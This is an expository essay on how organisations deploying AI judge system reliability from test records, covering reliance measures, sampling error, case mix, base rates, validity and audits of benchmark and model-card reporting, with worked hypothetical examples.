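# How deployers calibrate trust in AI systems from pre-deployment testing records

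## Test records, trust and reliance

Trust calibration is the match between people's confidence in a system and what the system can do. Organisations that use AI often have to calibrate their trust in systems they neither built nor tested. A hospital considering software to read chest X-rays, or an insurer considering a program to sort claims, starts with an account of tests that somebody else ran on somebody else's data, and has to decide from it how far to rely on the system in its own work.

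The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system and decides where, and under what supervision, it runs. The operator is the person who works with the outputs case by case, usually on the deployer's staff, such as a radiologist or claims handler. A test record is any information shared or published about how the system performed in tests before use. It may be a single accuracy figure on held-out data, which the developer kept out of training to use for testing. It may be a benchmark table of scores on public test sets, often with a column for each competitor. A model card or system card is a longer document in which the developer describes the system's purpose, the tests performed and where the results were poor. Some regulators publish summaries of the evidence behind an approval. A certificate may show only that the product met a standard.

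Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, describe how little a decision-maker has to go on when judging a model: its stated accuracy (the share of test cases it got right), its observed accuracy in her own limited experience, and her knowledge of the field. She can observe its accuracy only once the system is running, so when buying it she has only the test record and her knowledge of the field.

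### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's belief that the system will perform well, and reliance is acting on the system's output. Researchers measure trust by asking people and reliance by watching what they do. The distinction comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) places trust and reliance on a path from beliefs to attitudes, intentions and then behaviour. It defines trust a little more strictly than everyday usage does, as an attitude that rests on beliefs.

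Many things can keep trust from leading to reliance. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Operators who are confident in their own skill and doubtful of the machine tend to keep manual control. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. So a deployer whose staff survey shows high trust in a new tool still does not know whether the staff follow it.

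In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley introduced the terms the field uses for misplaced reliance. Misuse is overreliance, or following a system when one should not, and disuse is underreliance, or ignoring it when one should follow it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the crew of the *Royal Majesty*, a cruise ship that drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley blamed much disuse on false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering the base rate, meaning how common the condition is among the cases the system processes. They used "abuse" for designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effects on the people who work with it.

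The idea that trust should match capability is older still. Lee and See trace it to Muir (1987) and Lee and Moray (1994), and *The More You Know*, a study of automated driving by Kraus and colleagues (2019), also credits Muir. Lee and See plotted trust against capability. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, while points above it represent overtrust and points below it represent distrust. They added two properties that an average can hide. Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the machine as a whole.

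A hypothetical example shows why specificity matters to anyone using a test record. An insurer's claims program gets 98 per cent of typed claims right and 70 per cent of handwritten ones. The office receives equal numbers of each, so the program's overall accuracy is 84 per cent. The handlers, working alone, get 80 per cent of both kinds right. A manager who believes the program is 84 per cent accurate has trust that is perfectly calibrated to the average. If she tells her staff to follow the program on every claim, the office gets 84 per cent of claims right, but if they follow it only on typed claims and use their own judgement on handwritten ones, the office gets 89 per cent right.

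The second policy is calibrated reliance, which means relying on the system heavily where it is better than the alternative and little where it is worse. People who would be right 60 per cent of the time should follow a system that is right 70 per cent of the time on the same cases, but a certificate or accuracy figure for the system alone doesn't show how well they would do without it. In *Developing AI Trust*, an introduction for people who test military systems, Razin and Alexander (2024) include this comparison in their definition of trust, which is handing a system some of one's goals in the belief that one could not have done better alone. They also warn that vendors generally have an interest in maximising trust, which is different from calibrating it.

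### The deployer's two decisions

A deployer first decides whether to adopt the system, and if so for which cases, at which sites and with how much human review. Its operators then decide whether to follow each output. The insurer's claims director makes the adoption decision once, perhaps again at renewal, and bases it largely on documents. A claims handler decides fifty times a day whether to follow the system, with the claim in front of her. Parasuraman and Riley had already distinguished these decisions, treating use as something operators choose and implementation as something managers do.

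The adoption decision also determines how much the operator can decide. If the insurer lets the program pay small claims without review, no handler can overrule it, and the outcome depends on how well the director read the test record. If a handler reviews every claim, a poor adoption decision may do less harm, provided she can tell when the program is wrong.

Operators may never see the test record and only hear that the system "passed its tests" or that the other branch likes it. Lee and See describe how people form this kind of trust without direct contact, from reputation, gossip, standards and the category a thing belongs to. One experiment they cite, by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller in 1995, is closely relevant to test records because a wrong performance figure, heard second-hand, changed behaviour. People respond more slowly to warnings after they have met false alarms, but gossip that understated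 the false-alarm rate counteracted the slowdown.

The director and the handler also need different things from a record. Razin and Alexander argue that operators must understand what a system is designed to do and when to expect it to do so, while exactly how it works matters less. A regulator deciding whether to approve the system, or a commander deciding whether to use it, needs different evidence and a different level of confidence, so a single accuracy figure is unlikely to serve them all.

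### From the test to the operator's decision

Five steps lead from a test to an operator's decision. Someone tests the system on certain cases. Someone reports part of the results. A reader at the deploying organisation takes in the report and infers from it how the system will perform at her own site. Finally, the operators act.

Reliance can go wrong at any of these points. If the insurer's supplier tested only typed claims, the insurer cannot learn from the test records how the program handles handwritten ones, however carefully it reads them. If the supplier tested both kinds but published only the overall figure, the supplier knows how the program does on each kind but the insurer does not. The director may have the full results and misread them, for instance by taking overall accuracy for the chance that a particular rejection is correct. Or she may read them correctly but apply them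 to an office with a different case mix, the proportions in which different kinds of case occur. The program scores about 92 per cent in the test, where four in five claims are typed, but it will score 84 per cent in her office, where half are handwritten. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) states that measurements of a model hold for operations only if the data behind them represent the conditions of deployment. Even if the director avoids these mistakes, the handlers may ignore the program or follow it on every claim.

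Errors at different steps can cancel out. A director who subtracts ten points from every vendor's figure on principle would expect about 82 per cent, which is close to the truth, even though she knows nothing about handwriting. Good reliance at the end of the chain is therefore weak evidence that the earlier steps were sound.

No single kind of study follows the whole chain from test to outcome in many organisations. Audits of published records show what developers reported, but not whether buyers read it. Comparisons of test results with performance in use show whether the results would have been a safe basis for predicting performance, but they don't record what anyone inferred. Surveys and interviews rely on readers' own accounts of how they understood the records. Case reports can follow one organisation from test to outcome, and are often written because something went wrong there.

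Controlled experiments measure behaviour directly, but seldom the behaviour of deployers. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers, and seven experiments simulated the AI system. Such studies are much more informative about how a person with little training responds to advice on a screen than about how a claims director reads a model card. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) found no conclusive evaluations even on the narrower question of whether information about a model and its performance helps the people who receive it. Lee and See had warned in 2004 that supplying information would not be enough, because people absorb it through analogy and feeling as well as analysis.

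Reliance also affects later trust. Operators who use a system see how it performs and adjust their trust, but those who distrust it leave it off, learn little about it, and so have little reason to change their minds. Lee and See note that this problem is worst for automation that carries out actions, because nobody can watch it perform without relying on it, whereas a sceptic can still judge the quality of a system that only points things out. When trust is high, people monitor the system less often and may miss its faults. In both cases, a first impression from a test record can persist after experience should have corrected it.

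### Measuring reliance

In a typical reliance experiment, a participant gives a first answer, sees the system's answer, and then gives a final one. Yin and colleagues defined two measures for this design. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements with the system in which the participant changed to the system's answer.

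Suppose two handlers, Ann and Ben, judge the same ten claims, each of which should be either paid or referred. Their first answers are identical.

| Claims | First answer (both handlers) | System's answer | Ann's final answer | Ben's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | right | right | right (kept) | right (kept) |
| 6 | wrong | wrong | wrong (kept) | wrong (kept) |
| 7–8 | wrong | right | right (switched) | wrong (kept) |
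| 9–10 | right | wrong | right (kept) | wrong (switched) |

Ann's final answers match the system's on claims 1 to 8, an agreement fraction of 80 per cent. She disagreed with the system at first on four claims and switched on two of them, a switch fraction of 50 per cent. Ben has the same two fractions, but Ann finishes with nine right answers and Ben with five.

Another weakness of the agreement fraction is that it counts agreement the system did nothing to produce. A handler who never looked at the screen would still score 60 per cent here. Two independent judges who are each right nine times in ten on a two-way choice will agree 82 per cent of the time. This is a good reason to prefer the switching fraction, which Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) define slightly differently in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* and call the stricter measure. But neither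 fraction shows whether the person was right to follow the system. Raees and Papangelis found each fraction in eight of their 22 studies.

Telling Ann from Ben requires splitting the disagreements by who was right. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) does this with two rates. Overreliance is the share of disagreements with a wrong system in which the user switches to the system's answer. Underreliance is the share of disagreements with a correct system in which the user does not switch. Ann scores zero on both and Ben 100 per cent on both, so a person can overrely and underrely at once. These rates exclude claim 6, where handler and system made the same mistake, but an older convention that Raees and Papangelis describe counts it as overreliance. By that convention, Ann overrelied on one of the system's three errors.

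*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a useful baseline, the better of two policies: always following the human and always following the AI. Here both policies give seven right answers, so Ann scores above the baseline and Ben scores below it.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested four ways of showing advice from a system that combined several kinds of input. Appropriate reliance, meaning that people followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice, rose from 61.8 per cent of trials with the plainest display to 66.9 per cent with the richest. The advice was correct in 75 per cent of trials, so participants would have scored higher by always following it. Overall, they overrode about 28 per cent of the correct advice and 39 per cent of the incorrect advice, so they were somewhat able to tell the two apart, but not very.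 The richer displays led people to follow the advice more often without improving that ability.

Both fractions also work only when answers either match or do not. For numerical judgements, researchers use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) identifies as the only common measure that extends to them. If a handler values some damage at 1,000 pounds, sees the system's figure of 2,000 and settles on 1,500, the weight of advice is one half.

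Many systems show their output at once, so a deployer measuring reliance among its own staff has no record of their first answers and can't calculate the switch fraction. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a control group in experimental data to estimate how many people would have disagreed with the system without seeing its advice. If 40 of 100 unaided people disagree with the system on a case, and only 10 of 100 people who saw its advice do, the advice moved 30 of a possible 40, an acceptance rate of 75 per cent. The method sets the rate to zero where people moved away from the advice, so it doesn't distinguish this from advice that had no effect. An insurer could make the same calculation by running the program silently on a batch of claims, comparing its answers with the decisions of unaided handlers, and then giving the same claims to handlers who could see the output.

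## What a test record can and cannot justify

To judge how well deployers read test records, we need to compare their conclusions with what a perfect reader could conclude from the same records. In a hypothetical example, a benefits office buys a tool that marks application forms as complete or incomplete, so that clerks can write to applicants whose forms lack something. The supplier reports that the tool is 95 per cent accurate. The office manager needs to know how often the tool will be right on the forms her office receives, and when her clerks should accept its answer over their own.

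### Sampling error

If a supplier ran the tool on 1,000 forms and it got 950 right, its accuracy on those forms is exactly 95 per cent, but the manager will be processing other forms. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider population of similar questions). The manager wants the generalized figure, but the test only gives an estimate of it, since a different 1,000 forms of the same sort would have produced a slightly different score.

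Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95 per cent confidence interval. For a score p on n test cases, the standard formula is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

which gives 93.6 to 96.4 per cent for 950 right out of 1,000. The "95 per cent" in the interval's name has nothing to do with the tool's score. It means that if the supplier repeated the test many times with fresh forms, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

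A supplier that got 38 right out of 40 could also advertise 95 per cent. Here the standard formula gives an interval of 88 to 102 per cent, although accuracy cannot exceed 100. Methods suited to small samples give roughly 83 to 99 per cent, so the result could have come from a tool that errs on one form in six or one in a hundred. If the tool got all 40 right, the standard formula would give an interval of zero width, as if the test had proved the tool perfect, whereas an exact method would give 91 to 100 per cent.

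Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often the standard formula for confidence intervals fails. They simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 questions on systems whose true accuracy they had set. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95 per cent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which take a line or two of code.

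Rare failures are even harder to rule out. Suppose the supplier reports that the tool never lost an application in 300 trials. If the true rate of loss were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The result is therefore compatible with a failure rate close to 1 per cent, and an office with 10,000 applications a year could lose almost a hundred of them. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate is three divided by the number of trials. Severe crashes in automated driving are far rarer than this, and *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the distance needed to demonstrate a difference in safety at hundreds of millions of miles.

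All these intervals assume that the test cases are independent random draws from the population of interest, which is often false. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found random sampling in 17.1 per cent of them. Another 12.3 per cent took all their items from data that was already at hand. One of the paper's examples is a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on the exam doesn't predict how well it will handle large numbers.

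The tool's errors may also not be independent of each other. If the supplier's 1,000 forms came from 20 offices, 50 from each, and errors within an office were mildly correlated (a correlation of 0.1), the margin would be about 3.3 points either way instead of 1.4. A manager needs to know where the forms came from to make this correction.

### Case mix

Now suppose the supplier's test contained 900 typed forms, of which the tool got 882 right (98 per cent), and 100 handwritten forms, of which it got 68 right. Together these make the advertised 950. At the benefits office, however, 60 per cent of applications arrive handwritten. To estimate the tool's accuracy there, the manager multiplies its accuracy on each kind of form by that kind's share at her office and adds the results:

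accuracy at the office = (0.4 × 98%) + (0.6 × 68%) = 80%

The figure of 80 per cent is far below the interval of 93.6 to 96.4 per cent, which applied to forms like those in the supplier's test. Testing ten times as many forms in the same proportions would have narrowed that interval but not brought it closer to 80.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, illustrates the effect of weighting with a bridge whose spans alternate between two metres and eight metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets five metres. But someone walking across spends 80 per cent of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. If the walker can tolerate an average of no more than six, the engineer would wrongly judge the bridge acceptable. A benchmark that counts every category of task equally is misleading in the same way for a deployer whose work falls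 mostly in the weak categories. Doubling the number of pillars shortens the spans to one and four metres, but the walker still spends 80 per cent of the distance on the longer ones. Gans uses this to explain why users of a much better model can still run into surprising failures.

The weighted sum assumes that accuracy within each kind of form carries over from the test to the office. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (Groh, 2022) sets out the standard terms for how two datasets can differ. Under covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency but the right answer for any given input stays the same. The move from 10 to 60 per cent handwriting is a covariate shift, and the weighted sum accounts for it. Under concept shift, the right answer for a given input changes. If the government drops the requirement for a second signature, some forms that were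 incomplete last year are complete this year, and reweighting last year's results cannot correct for that change.

The assumption can also fail because the kinds are too broad. The supplier may have tested flat scans of neatly handwritten forms, while the office receives phone photographs of messy ones. Groh argues that most real differences combine several types of shift, and that the formal terms describe symptoms. The causes lie in how people created, collected and selected the data. Someone who knows the work can often guess at these causes, so a manager can ask who filled in the supplier's handwritten forms without knowing statistics.

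She could ask for finer categories, such as handwritten forms split into scanned and photographed, but each would contain fewer test cases. The 68 per cent already comes from only 100 forms and has an interval of about 58 to 76. When she combines it with the result for typed forms, her estimate of 80 per cent has a margin of about 5.5 points either way, four times the margin on the headline figure. In a test of 40 forms with the same mix, only four would be handwritten. If the tool got three of those right, its true accuracy on handwriting could be anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent.

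### Base rate

The tool also flags applications that may be fraudulent. The supplier reports 95 per cent sensitivity, meaning that the tool flags 95 per cent of fraudulent applications, and 95 per cent specificity, meaning that it does not flag 95 per cent of honest ones. A clerk who sees a flag wants to know how likely it is that the application is fraudulent.

At this office 2 per cent of applications are fraudulent, which is 200 in every 10,000. The tool flags 190 of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the 9,800 honest applications, which is 490. So there are 680 alarms, of which 190 are right, or about 28 per cent. In general, with a base rate b,

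share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

If half the applications in the supplier's test were fraudulent, 95 per cent of the alarms in the test were right. At this office, where 2 per cent of applications are fraudulent, the figure falls to 28 per cent even with the same tool, sensitivity and specificity. Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem, because it is 95 per cent in both settings, and a tool that never flagged anything would score 98 per cent at this office. An unflagged application is very likely to be legitimate, since only 10 of the 9,320 are fraudulent.

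*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) therefore reweights test scores to match the proportions in the data the classifier will run on, and weights each kind of error by how serious it is. Whether it is good enough for 28 per cent of alarms to be right depends on how serious those errors are. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI checks on US food benefits in which a person reviews each flagged case before payment. The simulation assumes that each review takes five minutes, whether or not the flag is right, and that reviews correct 80 per cent of the real errors flagged. Under these assumptions, the benefits office would spend about 57 hours reviewing its 680 alarms and would stop 152 frauds, which is roughly 22 minutes of work for each. That may be well worth the time. But if the clerks took each alarm as 95 per cent certain and stopped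 payment at once, 490 honest applicants would go without money.

### When to follow the tool

In the completeness check example, the manager has an estimate of the tool's accuracy at her office but nothing to compare it with. She has a senior colleague recheck a sample of past decisions and finds that her clerks, working alone, are right on 85 per cent of typed forms and 90 per cent of handwritten ones. Applicants who write by hand tend to make more obvious omissions. At her office's mix of forms, the clerks' overall accuracy is 88 per cent.

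| Policy | Typed forms (40%) | Handwritten forms (60%) | All forms at the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks decide everything | 85% | 90% | 88% |
| Follow the tool on everything | 98% | 68% | 80% |
| Follow the tool on typed forms only | 98% | 90% | 93.2% |

If the manager has only the headline figure, she compares 95 with 88 and tells the clerks to follow the tool on everything. The office then gets 800 more forms wrong in every 10,000 than before it bought the tool. If she corrects the headline figure for case mix, she compares 80 with 88 and sends the tool back. This is better, but it gives up the 520 extra forms in every 10,000 that the office could have got right by using the tool on typed forms. She can find the best policy only with the figures for each kind of form, and half of those have to come from her own office.

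The rule is to follow the tool when, given everything the clerk can see, it is more likely to be right than she is. If some errors do more harm than others, the clerk instead compares the expected harm of following the tool with that of relying on her own judgement. The tool's accuracy on handwritten forms is uncertain, but even the top of the interval, 76 per cent, is well below the clerks' 90, so the manager can be sure that clerks should rely on their own judgement for those forms.

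Gans reaches a similar result in a formal model. The payoff from using the AI on a task is 1 − σ²/q, where σ² is the expected squared error on that task and q is higher when mistakes do little harm or are easy to check. The payoff from not using it is zero. A user who can't see σ² for each task has to adopt or reject the tool as a whole, and should adopt it only if the average error is no greater than q. If users can see σ², they can use the tool only on tasks where the error is below q, and so can benefit even from a tool they should otherwise reject. Knowing the error on each task is less valuable when the average error is already well below q.

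How easily deployers can tell which cases a system will get wrong depends on how its errors are distributed. NIST compared two sets of tasks on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83 per cent. On word problems about small tables, the models performed fairly consistently on repeated attempts at the same question, but did much better on some questions than others. On formal logic problems, more of the variation came from models answering the same question differently on different attempts. Deployers can more easily avoid errors like those on the table problems by sorting cases, because the same cases tend to be hard each time.

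### Why matching the accuracy rate is not calibration

Agreeing with a 90 per cent accurate system 90 per cent of the time does not by itself make a person's reliance calibrated, because the result also depends on which answers she overrules. Suppose a clerk reviews 100 yes-or-no answers from the system and overrules ten. If she overrules exactly the ten wrong answers, she ends with 100 right. If she overrules ten correct answers, she ends with 80. If she overrules ten at random, she can expect 82, which is eight fewer than if she had followed the system every time. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which a system is right two-thirds of the time and a person follows it two-thirds of the time. Their joint accuracy can be anything from 33.3 to 100 per cent.

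A system's accuracy rate is a poor target for how often its user should agree with it. Suppose a system is right 90 per cent of the time. If a clerk can't tell which of its answers are wrong, and would be right less often on her own, she should agree with it every time.

This conclusion is contentious. Raees and Papangelis define appropriate reliance as requiring people to tell correct advice from incorrect, so they regard following an accurate system on everything as mere compliance. Compliance does have a weakness, because a person who complies won't notice if the system gets worse. But a clerk who can't tell the tool's good answers on typed forms from its bad ones gets 98 per cent right by complying and 85 per cent right by deciding for herself, so it would be odd to call deciding for herself more appropriate.

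### Separating two sources of loss

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* turns this reasoning into a measure. Guo and colleagues' "reliance level" is in effect the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI's recommendation.

The benefits office example illustrates the measure. The table gives the expected results for 10,000 forms, assuming that the clerks' errors and the tool's errors are independent within each kind of form.

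| Kind of form | Both right | Only the tool right | Only the clerk right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed (4,000) | 3,332 | 588 | 68 | 12 |
| Handwritten (6,000) | 3,672 | 408 | 1,728 | 192 |

The clerk and the tool disagree on 2,792 forms. The baseline is the score of the better of the two blanket policies, here 88 per cent. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses the available information to pick the better recommendation each time. If the only useful information is whether the form is typed, she follows the tool only on the 656 typed disagreements, giving a reliance level of 23.5 per cent and a score of 93.2 per cent. The 5.2-point gap between baseline and benchmark is the most the office can gain from having both the clerk and the tool.

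For example, two shifts of clerks could rely on the tool differently. The morning shift follows the tool in every disagreement over a typed form and in a random half of those over handwritten forms, and scores 86.6 per cent. The afternoon shift follows the tool in 23.5 per cent of disagreements, which is the ideal level, but does so regardless of whether the form is typed, and scores 86.1 per cent.

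To separate the causes, Guo and colleagues add the best score that an ideal decision-maker could reach if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. The benchmark minus this score is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. This score minus the person's actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues express both losses as a fraction of the possible gain, which is 5.2 points here. For the morning shift, the constrained ideal scores 86.6, the same as the shift itself, so its whole loss of 6.6 points is reliance loss. For the afternoon shift, the constrained ideal scores 93.2, the same as the benchmark, so its whole loss of 7.1 points is discrimination loss.

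The shifts need different advice. The morning shift would do better, up to 93.2, if it overruled the tool more often. The afternoon shift would reach 88 if it stopped using the tool, but it can't exceed 88 by changing how often it follows the tool until the clerks learn which forms to follow it on.

Guo and colleagues applied the measure to data from three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI of similar ability. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they encouraged overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this accounted for very little of their lost performance. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have achieved little.

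In the second experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their opinions. Participants who saw the AI's accuracy figure had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw highlighted words instead. This is surprising because a single figure is the same for every review and can't by itself show which answers to doubt. Guo and colleagues suggest that people learn from it how the AI's recommendations relate to the truth. Or people may have combined the figure with their own sense of certainty and deferred to the AI on the reviews they found hard.

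In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Participants who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's had less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss.

The approach also changes what counts as a mistake. When the clerk and the tool disagree on a typed form, only the tool is right in 588 of 656 cases, and only the clerk in the other 68. If nothing on those 68 forms could have warned the clerk, following the tool was the right decision, even though the outcome was wrong. The measures that grade each decision by its outcome would still count it as overreliance. If a manager disciplined her for it, she would learn to override the tool more often on typed forms and would make more errors.

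Like the switch fraction, the measure requires the clerks' unaided answers and doesn't suit numerical estimates. The benchmark also depends on what information the analyst counts as available. In the reanalyses, cases were often unique, and the main estimates used an upper bound in which the ideal decision-maker in effect knows how each case turned out. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate that grouped similar cases. Discrimination loss also doesn't show whether people misjudged the AI or themselves.

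### Starting from the claim

All of this arithmetic assumes that the supplier tested the right thing. Suppose the supplier's staff marked a test form complete if every box had something in it. The tool's 95 per cent is then how often it agreed with that check. The manager bought the tool so that fewer applicants would be paid late or paid the wrong amount, and a form with every box filled can still give the wrong income. The imagined system in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* has a similar limit. It checks whether a decision is correct given the information in the case file, so the simulation assumes that the system can catch some causes of error, such as data entry mistakes, but not others.

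What a test record can justify is a question of validity, a term from educational and psychological testing for how well evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) stresses that validity depends on the claim as well as the test. A high score on Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a system can solve textbook problems in linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. The paper calls textbook accuracy a criterion, which one can measure directly, and reasoning a construct, which one can only approach through proxies. The further the claim is from what the test measured, the more evidence it needs. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) reduces the framework to three questions for nontechnical readers: what exactly is the claim, what was tested, and do the two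 match?

In their review of benchmarks, Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks, and that only about half of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

Lin and colleagues argue that evaluators should start with the decision and ask what evidence it needs, instead of starting with whatever data exist. Their example is California's reports of disengagements, the occasions when a self-driving car under test stops driving itself. The counts are useful for monitoring, but companies choose their own routes and conditions, so a company with fewer disengagements may be driving on easier roads. Lin and colleagues want evaluators to specify in advance the capability being measured, the number of opportunities, the conditions, who records the events, and the comparison. They concede that the organisation with the best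 data often has an interest in the result. They propose openness about methods and outside replication, since excluding that organisation would often make a rigorous evaluation impossible.

Their argument concerns data from systems already in use, but it applies equally well to a purchase. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* offers a useful template, in which every measurement is of the amount of a concept in a population of instances. The supplier measured the share of correct completeness marks among 1,000 forms, nine-tenths of them typed. The manager's decision depends on a different claim, that the tool is right more often than her clerks are on the typed forms her office receives.

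She could test that claim with little effort by having clerks and the tool each check the same 200 of the office's own typed forms and asking a senior colleague to settle the disagreements. If the true accuracies are 98 and 85 per cent, she can expect a difference of about 13 points with an interval of roughly 8 to 18, which is enough to decide. The supplier's 1,000 forms can't answer the question, because no clerk from her office has checked them.

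Many deployers can't run even a test of this size before they buy. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest that they use the existing evidence to support a narrower claim. If the supplier's record breaks down results by kind of form, and the office's typed forms look like the supplier's, the record supports a trial of the tool on typed forms, even if the tool's performance on handwriting remains uncertain.

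## What published test records contain

The benefits office manager could find the best policy only because her supplier gave results for each kind of form and the number of forms tested. Few real suppliers publish this much detail. Researchers have audited public benchmark results, the model cards on a large download site and the summaries of authorised medical devices, and found large gaps in each, though not always the same ones.

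### Benchmark results

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) pooled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models on 635 benchmarks. The results came from 30 organisations through leaderboards, logs from testing software and direct contributions. The team then wrote software to check each score for missing accompanying information.

One check was whether anyone else could repeat the test. To pass, a report on most benchmarks had to give only the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, and the maximum length of the model's answers. For tests of agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, it also had to give the testing software, an evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one required setting. The maximum length was missing from 95.6 per cent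 and the temperature from 93.9 per cent, and no agent test came with its plan or limits.

Benchmark settings matter even to a deployer who will probably never repeat the benchmark, because they are part of what was tested. A model allowed thousands of words of reasoning may do much better than the same model cut off after a few hundred. An office that pays for output by length could easily choose a model based on its score with the higher limit, then use it with the lower one.

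Reuel and colleagues also measured how much background information came with each benchmark. They looked for 28 fields, including what the benchmark is meant to measure, how answers are scored, what uses it suits and its known limitations. The median benchmark scored 10.7 per cent, equivalent to three fields. The score and the type of score were always included.

The 10.7 per cent figure probably makes benchmark designers look worse than they are, since it better reflects how much context accompanies a score than how much exists. Much of the background came from cards that another program generates from papers and data repositories, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card. One field, on whether the benchmark is still maintained, is voluntary and new to Evaluation Cards, and nobody had filled it in. A reader could find more in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

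Of 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark, 98.2 per cent had results from one party only. In most cases, that party was an outside organisation, and nobody else checked its results. Developer-only results made up 15.1 per cent for agent benchmarks, 12.5 per cent for general ones and 0.8 per cent for safety ones. Agent benchmarks most resemble work an office might hand over entirely to an AI system, and buyers more often have only the developer's results for them.

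The audit found 181 cases in which several organisations reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of them (51.9 per cent), the scores differed by more than 5 per cent. Reuel and colleagues also give a much lower figure, 7.2 per cent, for the roughly 900 model-benchmark pairings with results from more than one party. This figure is probably lower because few of those pairings have two organisations' scores on the same metric, so most could not be compared.

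The threshold is crude because it is the same for long and short tests and makes no allowance for chance. On a 30-question test, two extra right answers move the score by 6.7 points, which could happen by luck on a second attempt. The 181 groups are also not a random sample, since organisations choose which results to check. Even so, the finding is a concern for anyone who relies on confidence intervals, which account for a different draw of test cases but not for another tester's settings or marking rules. If such choices often move a score by 5 per cent, the interval around a single report is too narrow, and a reader with only that report can't tell by how much.

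Developers left out more information than outside testers did. For 180 pairings that both reported, developers filled in none of the basic settings and outside testers filled in 16.6 per cent. Some outside testers use software that logs its settings automatically, which may explain much of the difference. Neither group gave most readers the information they would need to work out why two scores differ.

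Benchmark names can also hide which questions a model answered. Reuel and colleagues trace the statement that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, to a result reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That result is the model's accuracy on only the advanced part of MATH-500, a shorter version of MATH. A buyer who saw only "MATH: 99.4%" would have no reason to suspect this.

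### Model cards on Hugging Face

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined model cards as they stood in October 2022 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 (42.8 per cent) had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads.

Liang and colleagues used keywords to detect which of the usual sections each card contained.

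| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers filled in the training section most often, but deployers need it least. It is useful to people who want to build on a model, as many of the site's users did in 2022. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model needs the evaluation and limitations sections, but even among the most popular models, fewer than half of the cards had either one. Over time, the training section was becoming more common and the other two less common.

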